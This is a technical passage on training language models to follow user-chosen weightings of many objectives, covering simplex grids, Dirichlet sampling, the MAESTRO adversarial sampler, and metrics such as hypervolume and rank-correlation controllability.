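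A small L2 distance between weights guarantees a small loss of reward only if the differences in scores are also small. In the derivation of the transfer bound, the loss is at most the weighted sum of the differences between two policies' average scores, with v − w as the weights. That sum is at most the L2 distance between v and w times the L2 length of the list of score differences. With scores between 0 and 1, this length can be as large as √m for m objectives, or about 4.5 for twenty. An L2 distance of 0.2 then allows a loss of up to about 0.89.

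The guarantee is useful if a change of weights affects only a few objectives, but much weaker if it affects many. If four average scores move by 0.5 each and the rest stay the same, the length is 1 and the loss is at most 0.2. If all 89 criteria shift by 0.3, some up and some down, the length is 2.8 and the limit rises to 0.57. So before relying on the smaller grid, a developer would have to measure how much the average scores differ between models trained at different weightings.

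### Grids with no interior points

When H is less than m, every grid point has at least one weight of zero. A non-zero weight is at least 1/H, so m of them would sum to at least m/H, which is more than 1. All the points therefore lie on the boundary of the simplex, and training at them never involves balancing all the objectives at once.

If H is at least m, the number of interior points is C(H − 1, m − 1). With ten divisions, 36 of the 66 points are interior for three objectives, and 126 of the 1,001 are for five. For ten objectives, only one of the 92,378 points is interior, the centre. For twenty, none are, and each of the 20 million weightings gives zero weight to at least ten objectives.

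Researchers in evolutionary optimisation met this problem early. Their algorithms improve a population of candidate solutions over many generations, often with one candidate for each weight vector, so the grid sets the size of the population. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a large H makes the algorithm slow, and a small one leaves the population with too little variety. They describe a two-layer compromise, which they credit to NSGA-III, published by Deb and Jain in 2014, and MOEA/DD. The latter is a successor to MOEA/D, a widely used algorithm that splits a problem into many weighted ones.

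The outer layer is an ordinary coarse grid. The inner layer is a second coarse grid that the method shrinks towards the centre, replacing each weight w by

(1 − τ)/m + τw

with τ = 0.5 in both algorithms. A vertex of the second grid thereby moves halfway to the centre. The total number of weightings is the sum of the two grids' sizes.

For ten objectives, an outer layer with H = 3 has 220 points and an inner layer with H = 2 has 55. Each inner point gives every objective a weight of at least 0.05, so 55 of the 275 weightings use all ten objectives. A single grid would need 92,378 weightings to include even one that does.

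Two layers still leave large gaps. In this example, the centre is 0.8 from the nearest inner point in L1 distance. A weighting split evenly among six of the ten objectives is 1.0 from the nearest outer point and 0.93 from the nearest inner one. The layers give an algorithm some variety of direction, but they fall far short of a cover of radius 0.2, which takes at least 20,568 points.

Another option is to give up on even coverage. Li, Deb and Yao (2017), in *Integration of Preferences in Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization*, consider it inefficient or even infeasible to approximate the whole Pareto front when there are many objectives, and they doubt that a person could make sense of the result. They ask the decision maker for a target and pull the grid towards it. Each point moves along the line from the target's position on the simplex to the boundary. Points on the boundary stay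 there, so the grid still includes the extremes.

A parameter η sets how far the other points move. With η = 1, a point halfway between the target and the boundary moves to about 29% of the way out. The method adds no points, so weightings get closer together near the target and farther apart elsewhere. It suits a developer who knows roughly what users will ask for, but not one who promises good behaviour at any weighting. Li and colleagues tested it on problems with three to ten objectives.

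### Even weights give uneven trade-offs

Evenly spaced weights need not produce evenly spaced points on the Pareto front. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) shows that with an ordinary weighted sum they fail to do so even when the problem is convex, and some stretches of the front remain nearly empty. Das and Dennis's remedy, Normal-Boundary Intersection, uses the grid to set the starting points of a series of constrained searches, and the grid's even spacing carries over to the front. Developers who use the same grid as weights in a sum lose that property.

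In the earlier example with two possible answers and β = 0.2, moving from 40/60 to 50/50 raises the probability of the first answer by 23 percentage points, but moving from 0/100 to 10/90 raises it by only about one point. A user raising the weight from zero would notice almost no change at first and then a rapid change near the middle.

With two objectives, the front is a curve, and Jiang and colleagues correct the spacing by measuring the curve's length from one end to the point that each weight produces. They then choose the weights that divide the total length into equal parts. In the example, eleven equally spaced trade-offs require the two extremes and nine weightings between about 29/71 and 71/29. When no formula for the length exists, their method trains models at an initial set of weights, estimates the length from the gaps between neighbouring results, and uses the estimate to pick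 new weights. They prove that the estimate converges for two objectives. With more objectives, the front is a surface or a higher-dimensional shape, and its points have no natural order along which to measure length.

Williams and Cai propose an adaptive scheme that extends to more objectives. It starts from a coarse grid and subdivides only where neighbouring weightings lead to results that are far apart. It stops when too many of the new weightings lead to results already found. Since the starting grid has to be small, they suggest two divisions. With twenty objectives, that starting grid has 210 weightings, each with at most two non-zero weights. They leave computational tests to later work.

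Some of the training runs are redundant where the results bunch together, and the behaviour changes sharply from one grid point to the next where they lie far apart. The transfer bound holds even across these sharp changes, so an evenly spaced grid is a reasonable way to limit lost reward, but it does not give users a smooth range of behaviour.

### The cost of one training run per weighting

The separate runs by Lee and colleagues each took about 9.3 hours on an A100 graphics processor. The following estimates for larger grids assume the same time for each grid point and give the total time a single processor would need.

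| Objectives | Grid with H = 10 | Grid with radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 days | 14 days |
| 5 | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 10 | 98 years | 55,000 years |
| 20 | 21,000 years | about 5 × 10¹³ years |

These figures are extrapolations from one seven-billion-parameter model with two reward functions. Larger models take longer to train, and scoring each answer on twenty objectives adds more time. Faster hardware reduces the time, as does starting each run from a finished model at a neighbouring weighting. A developer with a thousand processors could train the H = 10 grid for ten objectives in about five weeks. None of these adjustments makes much difference at twenty objectives, where even the smallest conceivable cover of radius 0.2 would take about 300,000 years on one processor.

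Methods that train one specialist per objective and blend them afterwards avoid this growth. Lee and colleagues measured 18.53 hours of training for the two models in Rewarded Soups, which averages the specialists' parameters. At that rate, twenty specialists would take about 185 hours. The saving depends on the assumption that blended parameters give good behaviour at intermediate weightings, where the method does no training.

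A preference-conditioned policy also avoids a separate run for each weighting. Lee and colleagues train on 64 answers per update. With one answer per weighting, visiting every point of the H = 10 grid for twenty objectives would take about 313,000 updates. The grid of radius 0.2 would take about 7 × 10¹⁴ updates, so training can visit only a tiny fraction of it.

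## Drawing training weights from a Dirichlet distribution

A training run can draw a new weight vector at random for each prompt instead of working through a grid. Each draw takes almost no compute, whether there are two objectives or 89. Developers often draw from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters determine which weightings are common and which are rare.

### How α shapes the draws

The Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter αᵢ for each objective. Its density at a weight vector w is proportional to

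w₁^(α₁−1) · w₂^(α₂−1) · … · w_m^(α_m−1)

When all the parameters equal α, the distribution is symmetric across the m objectives and is usually written Dir(α). Each weight then has mean 1/m. A program can draw a set of weights by generating m independent random numbers from a gamma distribution with shape α and dividing each by their sum.

At α = 1, all the exponents are zero, so the distribution is uniform and each region of the simplex receives draws in proportion to its volume. With α above 1, the density peaks at the centre and falls to zero at the boundary. With α below 1, the density grows without limit towards the boundary, so draws gather near the faces and vertices. The table shows the effect for two objectives.

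| Distribution | One weight above 90% | Both weights between 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Dir(0.5) | 41% of draws | 26% of draws |
| Dir(1) | 20% | 40% |
| Dir(5) | 0.2% | 80% |

All three distributions have full support, but they differ in how often training visits a given region.

### Uniform draws with many objectives

Uniform sampling is a neutral choice for two objectives, but with many objectives, almost all the sampled weight vectors have the same general shape.

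Another way to make a uniform draw is to cut a stick of length 1 at m − 1 random places and use the lengths of the pieces as the weights. The first piece is longer than half the stick only if all m − 1 cuts land in the far half, which has probability 1/2^(m−1). The other pieces have the same chance by symmetry, and no two pieces can both exceed half. The probability that some objective holds more than half the weight is therefore

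m / 2^(m−1)

A related problem is whether the pieces of a broken stick can form a polygon, which is possible when no piece is longer than the others combined. *On the probability of forming polygons from a broken stick* (Verreault, 2021) cites a proof that n pieces can form a polygon with probability 1 − n/2^(n−1), which agrees with the formula above.

The largest weight averages (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)/m, and the L1 distance between two independent draws averages 2(m − 1)/(2m − 1).

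| Objectives | Chance that one weight exceeds half | Average largest weight | Average distance between two draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 31% | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.004% | 0.18 | 0.97 |

With twenty objectives, the three largest weights in a draw are about 18%, 13% and 10% on average, and the smallest averages 0.25%. The ten largest add up to about 83%. Draws differ mainly in which objectives get the large weights.

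If a user asks for 80% harmlessness, 20% helpfulness and nothing for the other eighteen objectives, a uniform draw is on average 1.8 away from this request in L1 distance, where the maximum is 2. For a user who wants all twenty objectives to count equally, the average distance is smaller but still 0.72. Most draws are also so far from one another that the transfer bound allows almost any loss of reward.

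### How often training comes near a given weighting

The volume calculation for grids also limits how often random draws land near a target. By that calculation, or by the Rogers–Shephard inequality, a result on the volumes of convex shapes that *Tight Stability Estimates Near the Simplex and Applications for the Banach-Mazur Distance* (2026) extends, the share of uniform draws within L1 distance ε of any target is at most

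C(2m − 2, m − 1) · (ε/2)^(m−1)

The share reaches this maximum when every weight in the target is at least ε/2, because the whole region then lies inside the simplex. The share is much smaller when the target is near a vertex. A draw is within 0.2 of a vertex only if the weight on that vertex's objective is at least 0.9, which has probability 0.1^(m−1).

Lee and colleagues trained their harmlessness and helpfulness model on the BeaverTails dataset, making one pass through about 30,000 training prompts with one weight vector per prompt. The last two columns of the table give the expected number of hits if a run of that length drew weight vectors uniformly.

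| Objectives | Share within 0.2 of a target, at most | Share within 0.2 of a given vertex | Hits near the target, at most | Hits near the vertex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 1% | 1,800 | 300 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.01% | 210 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 | 0.00003 |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.0001 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With three objectives, a training run of ordinary length samples every part of the simplex many times. With ten, it samples near a given balanced weighting about once, and it would need around a billion draws to land near a given vertex. The evenly spaced grid of radius 0.2 for ten objectives includes every vertex and has only 52 million points, so random sampling is less efficient than the grid at the corners.

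Random sampling avoids listing a grid of weights, but it does not cover the simplex. With twenty objectives, the policy's behaviour at a requested weighting depends almost entirely on how the network generalises from weightings sampled far from it.

### The same α at different numbers of objectives

Lowering α moves draws towards the boundary, so a developer might hope to correct the problem by choosing a smaller value. The effect of any fixed α, however, changes with the number of objectives. Under Dir(α), the variance of one weight is

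(m − 1) / (m²(mα + 1))

For two objectives at α = 1, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.29, large enough for draws to range across the whole segment. For twenty objectives at the same α, it is 0.048 around an average of 0.05. α enters the variance formula through the product mα, so increasing the number of objectives m reduces the variance in the same way as raising α, and the smaller average reduces it further.

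The next table gives the chance that one objective holds more than half the weight. In the last column, α decreases as objectives are added.

| Objectives | Dir(0.5) | Dir(1) | Dir(5) | Dir(1/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 75% | 27% | 93% |
| 5 | 58% | 31% | 0.4% | 84% |
| 10 | 15% | 2% | under 0.001% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 0.004% | under 0.001% | 73% |

Dir(0.5) concentrates near the extremes when there are two objectives, but with twenty, fewer than one draw in a hundred gives any single objective more than half the weight. A developer who tunes α on two objectives and reuses the value for twenty therefore trains on a very different distribution.

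With α = 1/m, draws often have one dominant objective, however large m is. *Dirichlet draws are sparse with high probability* (Telgarsky, 2013) proves that, with probability at least 1 − 1/m, at most 6 ln(m) of the weights reach 1/m. Because ln(m) grows slowly, this bound is informative when m is in the hundreds or more, but at m = 20 it allows 17 of the 20 weights to reach 0.05. A direct calculation for m = 20 gives an average of 2.9 such weights, compared with 7.5 under uniform sampling. *Minimax Optimal Bayesian Aggregation* (2014), a statistics paper on combining estimators, also divides the parameter by a power of m and shows that the draws then concentrate near vectors with few non-zero weights.

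Balanced weightings almost never appear when α is small. With twenty objectives, uniform draws give every objective at least 1% of the weight about 1.4% of the time, while draws from Dir(1/20) do so fewer than three times in a billion. No single α therefore regularly trains the model for both users who care about two objectives and users who care about all twenty. A developer could mix several values of α, but each would then get only part of the training budget.

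### Drawing a subset of objectives first

A more direct way to train on sparse weightings is to choose k of the m objectives at random, draw their weights uniformly, and set the other weights to zero. With twenty objectives and k = 2, there are 190 possible pairs, and up to 20% of the draws for a pair fall within 0.2 of a given target on that pair. About one draw in 950 therefore falls within 0.2 of a target such as 70% harmlessness and 30% helpfulness, or roughly 32 hits in 30,000 draws. Sampling uniformly over all twenty objectives would give at most 0.0001 expected hits in the same number of draws.

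The advantage shrinks as k rises. There are 1,140 triples, and a run that sampled only triples would come near a given three-objective target about 1.6 times on average. For subsets of four objectives, the expected number is 0.12. In a run of this length, subset sampling therefore covers pairs easily but barely covers triples.

If harmlessness has zero weight, the reward does not distinguish between two answers that differ only in harm. Lee and colleagues note that at the boundary of the simplex, an optimal policy may leave an objective with zero weight worse than it needs to be. Giving each unselected objective a small positive weight would avoid this, but it would also move the draws slightly away from the faces.

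None of the samplers that Lee and colleagues review first draws a subset of objectives and then divides the weight within it. Panacea comes closest. It samples uniformly but draws the vertices more often, which amounts to mixing in subsets of size one. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) reports that P-MORL, an earlier prompt-based method, uses binary weights. Each objective is then either on or off, so a user can't ask for a 70/30 split between two objectives.

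### How results depend on α

The experiments that vary α use two objectives, so they test the choice between extreme and balanced draws without the complications of high dimension. Even with two objectives, no single value of α works best everywhere.

Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of policy on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, using weights drawn from Dir(0.5), Dir(1) or Dir(5). Dir(5), which concentrates draws near equal weights, gave the best front of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. In the second case, the front collapsed, meaning the policy produced much the same trade-off whatever weights it received. Training with Dir(0.5) restored the spread.

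Other groups have also found that results depend on α. Gupta and colleagues chose α = 1.0 for one dataset and 0.7 for another, and raising α had opposite effects on the two. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) found in *Conditioned Language Policy* that lowering α from 1 to 0.3 may make a model easier to steer but might also make the front slightly worse.

A plausible explanation is that the policy learns different things from weights drawn near the centre and weights drawn near the extremes. Extreme weightings give it a strong incentive to tell objectives apart, because an answer that earns a high reward at 95/5 may earn a low one at 5/95. Balanced weightings give it practice in combining objectives in one answer, but less incentive to tell them apart, because the difference in reward between 45/55 and 55/45 is small. Which kind of practice a policy lacks would depend on the objectives and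 the starting model. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

With two objectives, a developer can try several values of α, with one training run for each. This becomes harder when different objectives need different parameters. Trying every combination of three values for each of twenty objectives would take 3²⁰ runs, or about 3.5 billion.

### Why an average can neglect a small region

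As the earlier example of a hard region showed, training on the average reward can favour a policy that neglects a small part of the simplex. In the general version that Lee and colleagues prove, the hard region receives a share p of the draws, and the neglectful policy earns Δ less than its rival inside the region and Δ more outside it. Its average is then higher by

(1 − 2p)Δ

but its worst-case reward is lower by Δ, provided the hard region was already the worst-served part of the simplex.

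A change that gains g outside the region and loses D inside it raises the average whenever (1 − p)g exceeds pD. One example is the region where one of twenty objectives holds more than half the weight, which contains many of the weightings a user might plausibly request. Under uniform sampling, p is about 0.00004 for this region, so a change that lost the entire reward range of 1 there would still raise the average if it gained slightly more than 0.00004 everywhere else.

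The argument applies only if improving performance in one region requires worsening it in another. If simultaneous ε-realizability holds with ε = 0, optimizing the average does not require sacrificing any region. In practice, a rarely sampled region has little influence on how the model uses its limited capacity.

### Moving the distribution during training

Lee and colleagues respond to this problem by changing the distribution as training proceeds. Their method, MAESTRO, treats training as a game between the policy and an adversary that controls the Dirichlet parameters. The policy tries to raise the expected weighted reward, and the adversary tries to lower it by shifting the draws:

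max over policies, min over α, of the average of J(π given w, w) for w drawn from Dir(α)

Here α has one parameter per objective, so the distribution can favour some objectives over others. The average weight on objective i is αᵢ/S, where S is the sum of the parameters, and a larger S brings the draws closer to that average. All the parameters start at 1, so the first draws are uniform over all possible weight vectors.

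Each round of training has four steps.

1. The program draws eight prompts, each with a weight vector from the current distribution. The policy answers them, and the reward models score the answers.
2. The program converts each score into a number between 0 and 1 that shows how it compares with the same objective's scores for the other seven answers. The weighted sum of these numbers is the answer's payoff R.
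3. The adversary updates α to make weightings with low payoffs more likely.
4. The program draws 64 prompts with weight vectors from the new distribution, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy on the resulting answers. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

The conversion in the second step stops an objective with numerically large rewards from dominating the adversary's update. The policy itself trains on the original rewards.

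For the third step, let b be the average payoff in the batch of eight. The adversary computes, for each objective i,

gᵢ = average of (R − b) · (log wᵢ − ψ(αᵢ) + ψ(S))

The function ψ is the digamma function, and ψ(αᵢ) − ψ(S) is the average value of log wᵢ under the current distribution. The second bracket is therefore positive when a draw gave objective i more weight than expected on a logarithmic scale. If draws with a high wᵢ tend to have high payoffs, gᵢ is positive, and the adversary lowers αᵢ:

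αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−ηgᵢ)

The learning rate η is 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three.

For example, suppose α = (1, 1), so the average of log wᵢ is −1, and a batch has only two answers. The answer at weights (0.9, 0.1) has a payoff of 0.7, and the answer at (0.5, 0.5) has a payoff of 0.3. Then g₁ is 0.059 and g₂ is −0.161. With η = 0.1, the parameters become 0.994 and 1.016, and the average weight of the second objective rises from 50% to about 50.5%. One step changes little, but a pass through 30,000 prompts in batches of 64 takes about 470 steps.

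This update is a form of mirror descent, which takes a gradient step in transformed coordinates, here the logarithms of the parameters. An ordinary gradient step could make a parameter negative, which the Dirichlet distribution does not allow. Adding to the logarithm multiplies the parameter by a positive number, so it stays positive. The program also keeps every parameter between 0.001 and 100. Without the lower limit, the variance of the second bracket could grow without bound, and a few draws could move α far in the wrong direction.

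A simpler adversary would pick the single worst weight vector at each step. Lee and colleagues avoid this because training would then improve only that one weighting, and the target could jump whenever a different one became the worst. A Dirichlet distribution spreads practice over a neighbourhood instead. The cap of 100 controls how tightly it can concentrate, and they prove that the resulting worst-case average exceeds the true minimum by at most

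L · (√(m/(α_max + 1)) + 2m·α_min/α_max)

where L is the most that the policy's weighted reward can change per unit of L1 distance, and α_min and α_max are the two limits on the parameters. For two objectives the bound is about 0.14L. With the same limits it grows to about 0.45L for twenty objectives, and restoring it to 0.14L would take a cap of about 1,000.

### What the experiments show

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with four other methods on BeaverTails, with five random seeds per experiment. Rewarded Soups blends specialist models, one per objective. Bone Soups also blends specialists, but trains each on a skewed mixture of the rewards. Rewards-in-Context puts target rewards in the prompt, and Panacea builds the preference weights into the model's parameters. A method's worst-case score is its lowest weighted reward across the eleven tested weightings.

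| Method | Worst case, harmless–helpful | Worst case, humour–helpful | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | GPU hours, harmless–helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.084 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 0.665 | 9.48 | 6.98 | at least 18.78 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 0.196 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 20.37 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.293 | 0.349 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 18.53 |
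| Rewards-in-Context | 0.024 | −0.049 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 20.12 |

The gaps between MAESTRO and the next-best method are much larger than the variation between seeds. Lee and colleagues also rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness answers with reward models not used in training, and MAESTRO stayed ahead while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind.

The advantage disappears on summarisation, where the objectives are summary quality and faithfulness to the original post. MAESTRO's hypervolume is 1.478 and Bone Soups' is 1.470, a difference much smaller than the variation between seeds. MAESTRO's worst-case score of −0.282 ranks fourth of the five.

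These comparisons show that the whole method works well on conversational tasks, but they do not isolate the adversary's contribution, because the other methods also differ from MAESTRO in how the weights enter the model and in whether they train at intermediate weightings. MAESTRO also has the highest average weighted reward on both BeaverTails pairs. If its main advantage came from shifting effort towards the worst-served weightings, we would expect some loss in the average. A large part of the gap may therefore come from training one prompt-conditioned policy directly with reinforcement learning.

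The comparison with fixed Dirichlet distributions is a better test because it changes only how the weights are drawn. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO covered about the same range of trade-offs as Dir(5) and did somewhat better at each point. For humour and helpfulness, its front was substantially better than those of all three fixed distributions. The size of the benefit is uncertain because Lee and colleagues present these results only as plotted fronts and leave the fixed distributions out of the five-seed tables. The adversary adds little computation, requiring eight extra answers for every 64 used to train the policy.

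### Low reward and avoidable loss

The adversary looks for weightings with low reward, which are not always the ones where the policy could improve most. Suppose a policy always chooses the best of the three invented assistants from the first section for each weighting. It earns 0.90 at 0/100 and at 100/0, but only 0.65 at 50/50, because the objectives conflict there. An adversary that minimises reward would concentrate training near 50/50, even though this policy cannot improve there.

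If the policy earned 0.75 at 0/100 instead of 0.90, it could gain 0.15 there, but the adversary would still favour the middle, since 0.75 is higher than 0.65. Converting the scores to ranks would not reliably correct this, because ranking removes differences between the objectives' average scores, and under uniform draws the two objectives here already have the same average.

Lee and colleagues observed that the weighted reward was far higher at the two vertices than near the centre. They take this as evidence that the adversary concentrates on genuinely conflicting trade-offs, but the highest achievable weighted reward is convex in the weights, so it tends to be lower near the centre even for a perfect policy.

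An adversary could instead minimise the policy's reward minus opt(w), the best achievable reward at the same weighting. But opt(w) is unknown, and the upper bounds that convexity provides require separately trained models.

### Whether the adversary can handle more objectives

Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO with at most three objectives. With three, its plotted front covered a wider region than those of the two soup methods and Rewards-in-Context. Three features of the method make it uncertain whether this benefit would hold with many more objectives.

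The adversary estimates each step from only eight answers. Suppose, to simplify, that the payoff scores do not depend on the weights, that one objective's score is 0.2 above the average of all the objectives, and that payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.1. With two objectives and uniform draws, the correct value of gᵢ is 0.1, and the random error from eight answers is about 0.035. With twenty objectives, the correct value falls to 0.01, because each parameter has less influence on the average payoff, while the error is about 0.045. The adversary would need roughly 160 answers per step to make the error as small as the correct value. Errors partly cancel over hundreds of steps, but the policy changes over those steps too, so old estimates go out of date. Lee and colleagues describe the update as a heuristic, because the rank-based payoff does not give an exact gradient of the game they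 define.

A single Dirichlet distribution also cannot concentrate well on several separate hard regions. Suppose a policy performs badly at weightings between 20/80 and 30/70 and between 70/30 and 80/20, but well elsewhere. Uniform sampling puts 20% of its draws in these two bands. The best Dirichlet distribution with equal parameters for both objectives raises this to only about 22%. The adversary can put a much larger share in one band, but only by drawing less from the other. This limitation worsens with more objectives, because the number of pairs that could conflict grows with the square of m, while the distribution has only m parameters. Any two weights in a Dirichlet distribution are also negatively correlated, so it cannot focus on one pair of objectives in some draws and a different pair in others. A mixture of several Dirichlet distributions could do this, but it would have more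 parameters to estimate from the same answers.

Choosing better weightings does not help when the weights make little difference to the reward. Lee and colleagues paired the faithfulness reward with a different reward model for summary quality. The two reward models ranked answers almost independently, agreeing on 43.8% of pairs. MAESTRO then collapsed to a single point, giving nearly identical answers at every weighting. Separately trained models spread out only slightly, so there was little trade-off to learn, but the conditioned policy did not learn even that. MAESTRO did not collapse this way with the original pair of summarisation rewards, which agreed on 43.6% of pairs, so the agreement rate alone does not predict when a policy will stop responding to its weights.

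## Measuring whether a policy follows its weights

To test whether a preference-conditioned model works across the simplex, researchers choose a set of weightings, have the model answer the same prompts under each one, and score every answer on every objective. They average the scores to get m numbers per weighting, one for each objective, and then condense these into a few summary metrics. A model that ignores its weights can do well on several of the usual metrics, and some metrics can be high even for a model that does the opposite of what its weights specify.

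### Summaries that lose the link between weights and answers

Hypervolume depends only on the set of scores that a model reached, not on which weighting produced which scores. Expected utility has the same weakness, although the weights do appear in its formula:

EU = average over w of (max over s in F of w·s)

F is the set of all score lists from the test. For each weighting w, the formula uses the list in F that scores best under w, even if the model produced that list when given a different weighting. De las Heras Molins and colleagues object that this assumes a perfectly rational choice of policy, which conditioning does not guarantee. Lee and colleagues instead report the average weighted reward, which scores the model at each w only on the answers it gave when conditioned on w.

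Three hypothetical models that imitate the frank, cautious and refusing assistants from the first section can illustrate the difference. The first behaves like the best assistant at each of the eleven weightings. The second always behaves like the cautious one. The third reverses its weights, so it behaves like the frank assistant when asked for 100% harmlessness.

| Measure | Responsive model | Always cautious | Backwards model |
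|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Expected utility | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Average weighted reward | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Lowest weighted reward | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

Hypervolume and expected utility cannot distinguish the backwards model from the responsive one. Average weighted reward can, but the model that ignores its weights scores only 0.10 below the responsive one on it, because a compromise does fairly well under most weightings.

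A model's hypervolume also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Lee and colleagues place the reference point just below the worst score of any method in the comparison, so adding one weak method can change every other method's hypervolume.

Hypervolume has two further problems when there are many objectives. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents allocate a city's resources, notes that exact values take a lot of computation. Hypervolume is also biased towards the middle of the reward space. Suppose a model has one balanced behaviour that scores 0.8 on every objective, and one specialist behaviour per objective that scores 1 on its own objective and 0.3 on the others. With two objectives, losing both specialist behaviours cuts the hypervolume from 0.76 to 0.64. With twenty objectives, losing all twenty cuts it by less than one part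 in ten million, even though the model no longer serves any vertex of the simplex.

### The worst-served weighting and the gap

Lee and colleagues add two measures of how evenly a model serves its users. The minimum scalarized return is the lowest weighted reward across the tested weightings, and the preference gap is the highest weighted reward minus the lowest. They warn that a small gap can mean the model ignores the preference weights it is given.

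A model that ignores its weights has one fixed list of scores, so its weighted reward changes only because the weights in the sum change. Across the whole simplex, its gap equals its highest score minus its lowest, which is zero if it scores the same on every objective. A perfect model usually has a larger gap, because the best achievable reward tends to be higher near the vertices than in the middle. In the table above, the always-cautious model has the smallest gap of the three.

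The measures also give conflicting results in real experiments. On the harmlessness and helpfulness task, Panacea's gap of 1.25 was close to MAESTRO's 1.16, but its reward on its worst-served weighting was less than half of MAESTRO's. On summarisation, Panacea had the highest average weighted reward of the five methods, but also the lowest hypervolume, the lowest worst case and the widest gap.

Subtracting the model's weighted reward from the best achievable reward at the same weighting would be more informative. The largest shortfall is 0 for the responsive model, 0.30 for the always-cautious one and 0.80 for the backwards one. This method needs separate training runs, which are practical at only a few weightings.

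### The controllability study

In May 2026, de las Heras Molins and colleagues proposed measuring controllability directly. They use a function to rate how well the rewards respond to the weights on one objective. Controllability for that objective is the average rating over the simplex, and total controllability is the sum over objectives. They want the response to be predictable, meaning rewards depend on the weights in a structured way, and distinguishable, meaning different weightings produce measurably different rewards.

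They recommend a rank correlation for the rating. It compares the order of the test weightings by weight on an objective with their order by reward earned on that objective. Spearman's coefficient is 1 if the orders agree, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. For both objectives, it is 0.94 for the responsive model above and −0.94 for the backwards model. The responsive model falls short of 1 only because several weightings tie. The coefficient is undefined for the always-cautious model because its rewards never change.

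They tested the idea on reinforcement-learning agents in three games, each with three objectives.

- In Tetris, the agent earns rewards for clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them.
- In Snake, many snakes share a grid. Each earns rewards for eating food and the remains of other snakes, and loses reward for collisions.
- In MOBA, a simplified battle-arena game, two teams of five earn rewards for gaining experience and destroying towers, and lose reward for dying.

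MOPPO, the agent under test, is a multi-objective version of PPO that receives the weights as an input. One baseline trains with the same changing weights in its reward, but its network doesn't receive them. The other is ordinary PPO with a single reward. Neither baseline can respond to a user's weights. The researchers trained 30 agents per method and game, selected the best by task performance and evenly weighted return, and tested at 30 evenly spaced weightings.

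| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | PPO | 1.330 | 2.307 | 0.788 |
| MOBA | MOPPO without weights | 0.345 | 1.648 | 0.764 |
| MOBA | MOPPO | 0.365 | 1.690 | 0.848 |
| Snake | PPO | 1.168 | 1.990 | 0.783 |
| Snake | MOPPO without weights | 0.310 | 1.762 | 0.760 |
| Snake | MOPPO | 1.021 | 1.971 | 0.783 |
| Tetris | PPO | 0.127 | 5.680 | 0.651 |
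| Tetris | MOPPO without weights | 0.118 | 5.706 | 0.646 |
| Tetris | MOPPO | 0.428 | 5.817 | 0.716 |

Ordinary PPO beats the only controllable agent on hypervolume and expected utility in two of the three games. In MOBA, PPO's hypervolume is more than three times as large. PPO scores higher because it plays better, and both measures increase with better play whether or not anyone can steer the agent.

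Cosine similarity measures the angle between the weight vector and the list of rewards, and some earlier work used it to measure control. The agents tie on this metric in Snake and differ only slightly elsewhere. One reason is that the cosine similarity of two lists of non-negative numbers is never negative. With three objectives and uniformly drawn weights, a policy that earned equal rewards regardless of the weights would average about 0.84.

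A fourth standard measure, sparsity, averages the squared gaps between neighbouring points on the front. It does single out MOPPO, giving it the worst value in every game. Researchers usually prefer a dense front, which has low sparsity, but an agent that barely varies its behaviour also has a very dense front.

The rank correlations for MOPPO show which objectives a user can control.

| Game | First objective | Second objective | Third objective |
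|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | avoiding death 0.520 | experience 0.737 | towers 0.056 |
| Snake | food −0.160 | remains −0.655 | avoiding collisions 0.959 |
| Tetris | line clearing 0.874 | dropping 0.733 | rotating 0.695 |

In Tetris, every objective responds to its weight. In Snake, a higher weight on avoiding collisions reliably reduces them, but the agent eats fewer remains when the weight on eating them is higher (correlation −0.655). De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that the design of that reward is the cause. The three Snake correlations average 0.05, so reporting only the average would hide both the excellent control over collisions and the reversed control over eating remains.

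The study's agents are small networks, not language models. They train in minutes and earn rewards fixed by the rules of a game, so the correlations are weak evidence of how well a chat assistant would respond to its weights. The criticism of hypervolume and expected utility still applies to language models because it follows from the formulas for those metrics.

### What a rank correlation can miss

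A rank correlation between a weight and its reward doesn't measure how much the reward changes. If the reward increases at every step as the weight goes from 0 to 1, but only from 0.500 to 0.501 overall, the coefficient is 1, although no user would notice the change. It therefore helps to also report the range of each reward, alongside the range that separately trained specialists reach.

The other weights can also distort the result. Suppose only two policies exist, scoring (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) on objectives A, B and C. At weights (0.4, 0.6, 0), the best policy scores 0 on A. At (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the best policy scores 1 on A, even though A has a lower weight. So even a perfect policy can score below 1 on this measure when the test weightings vary freely.

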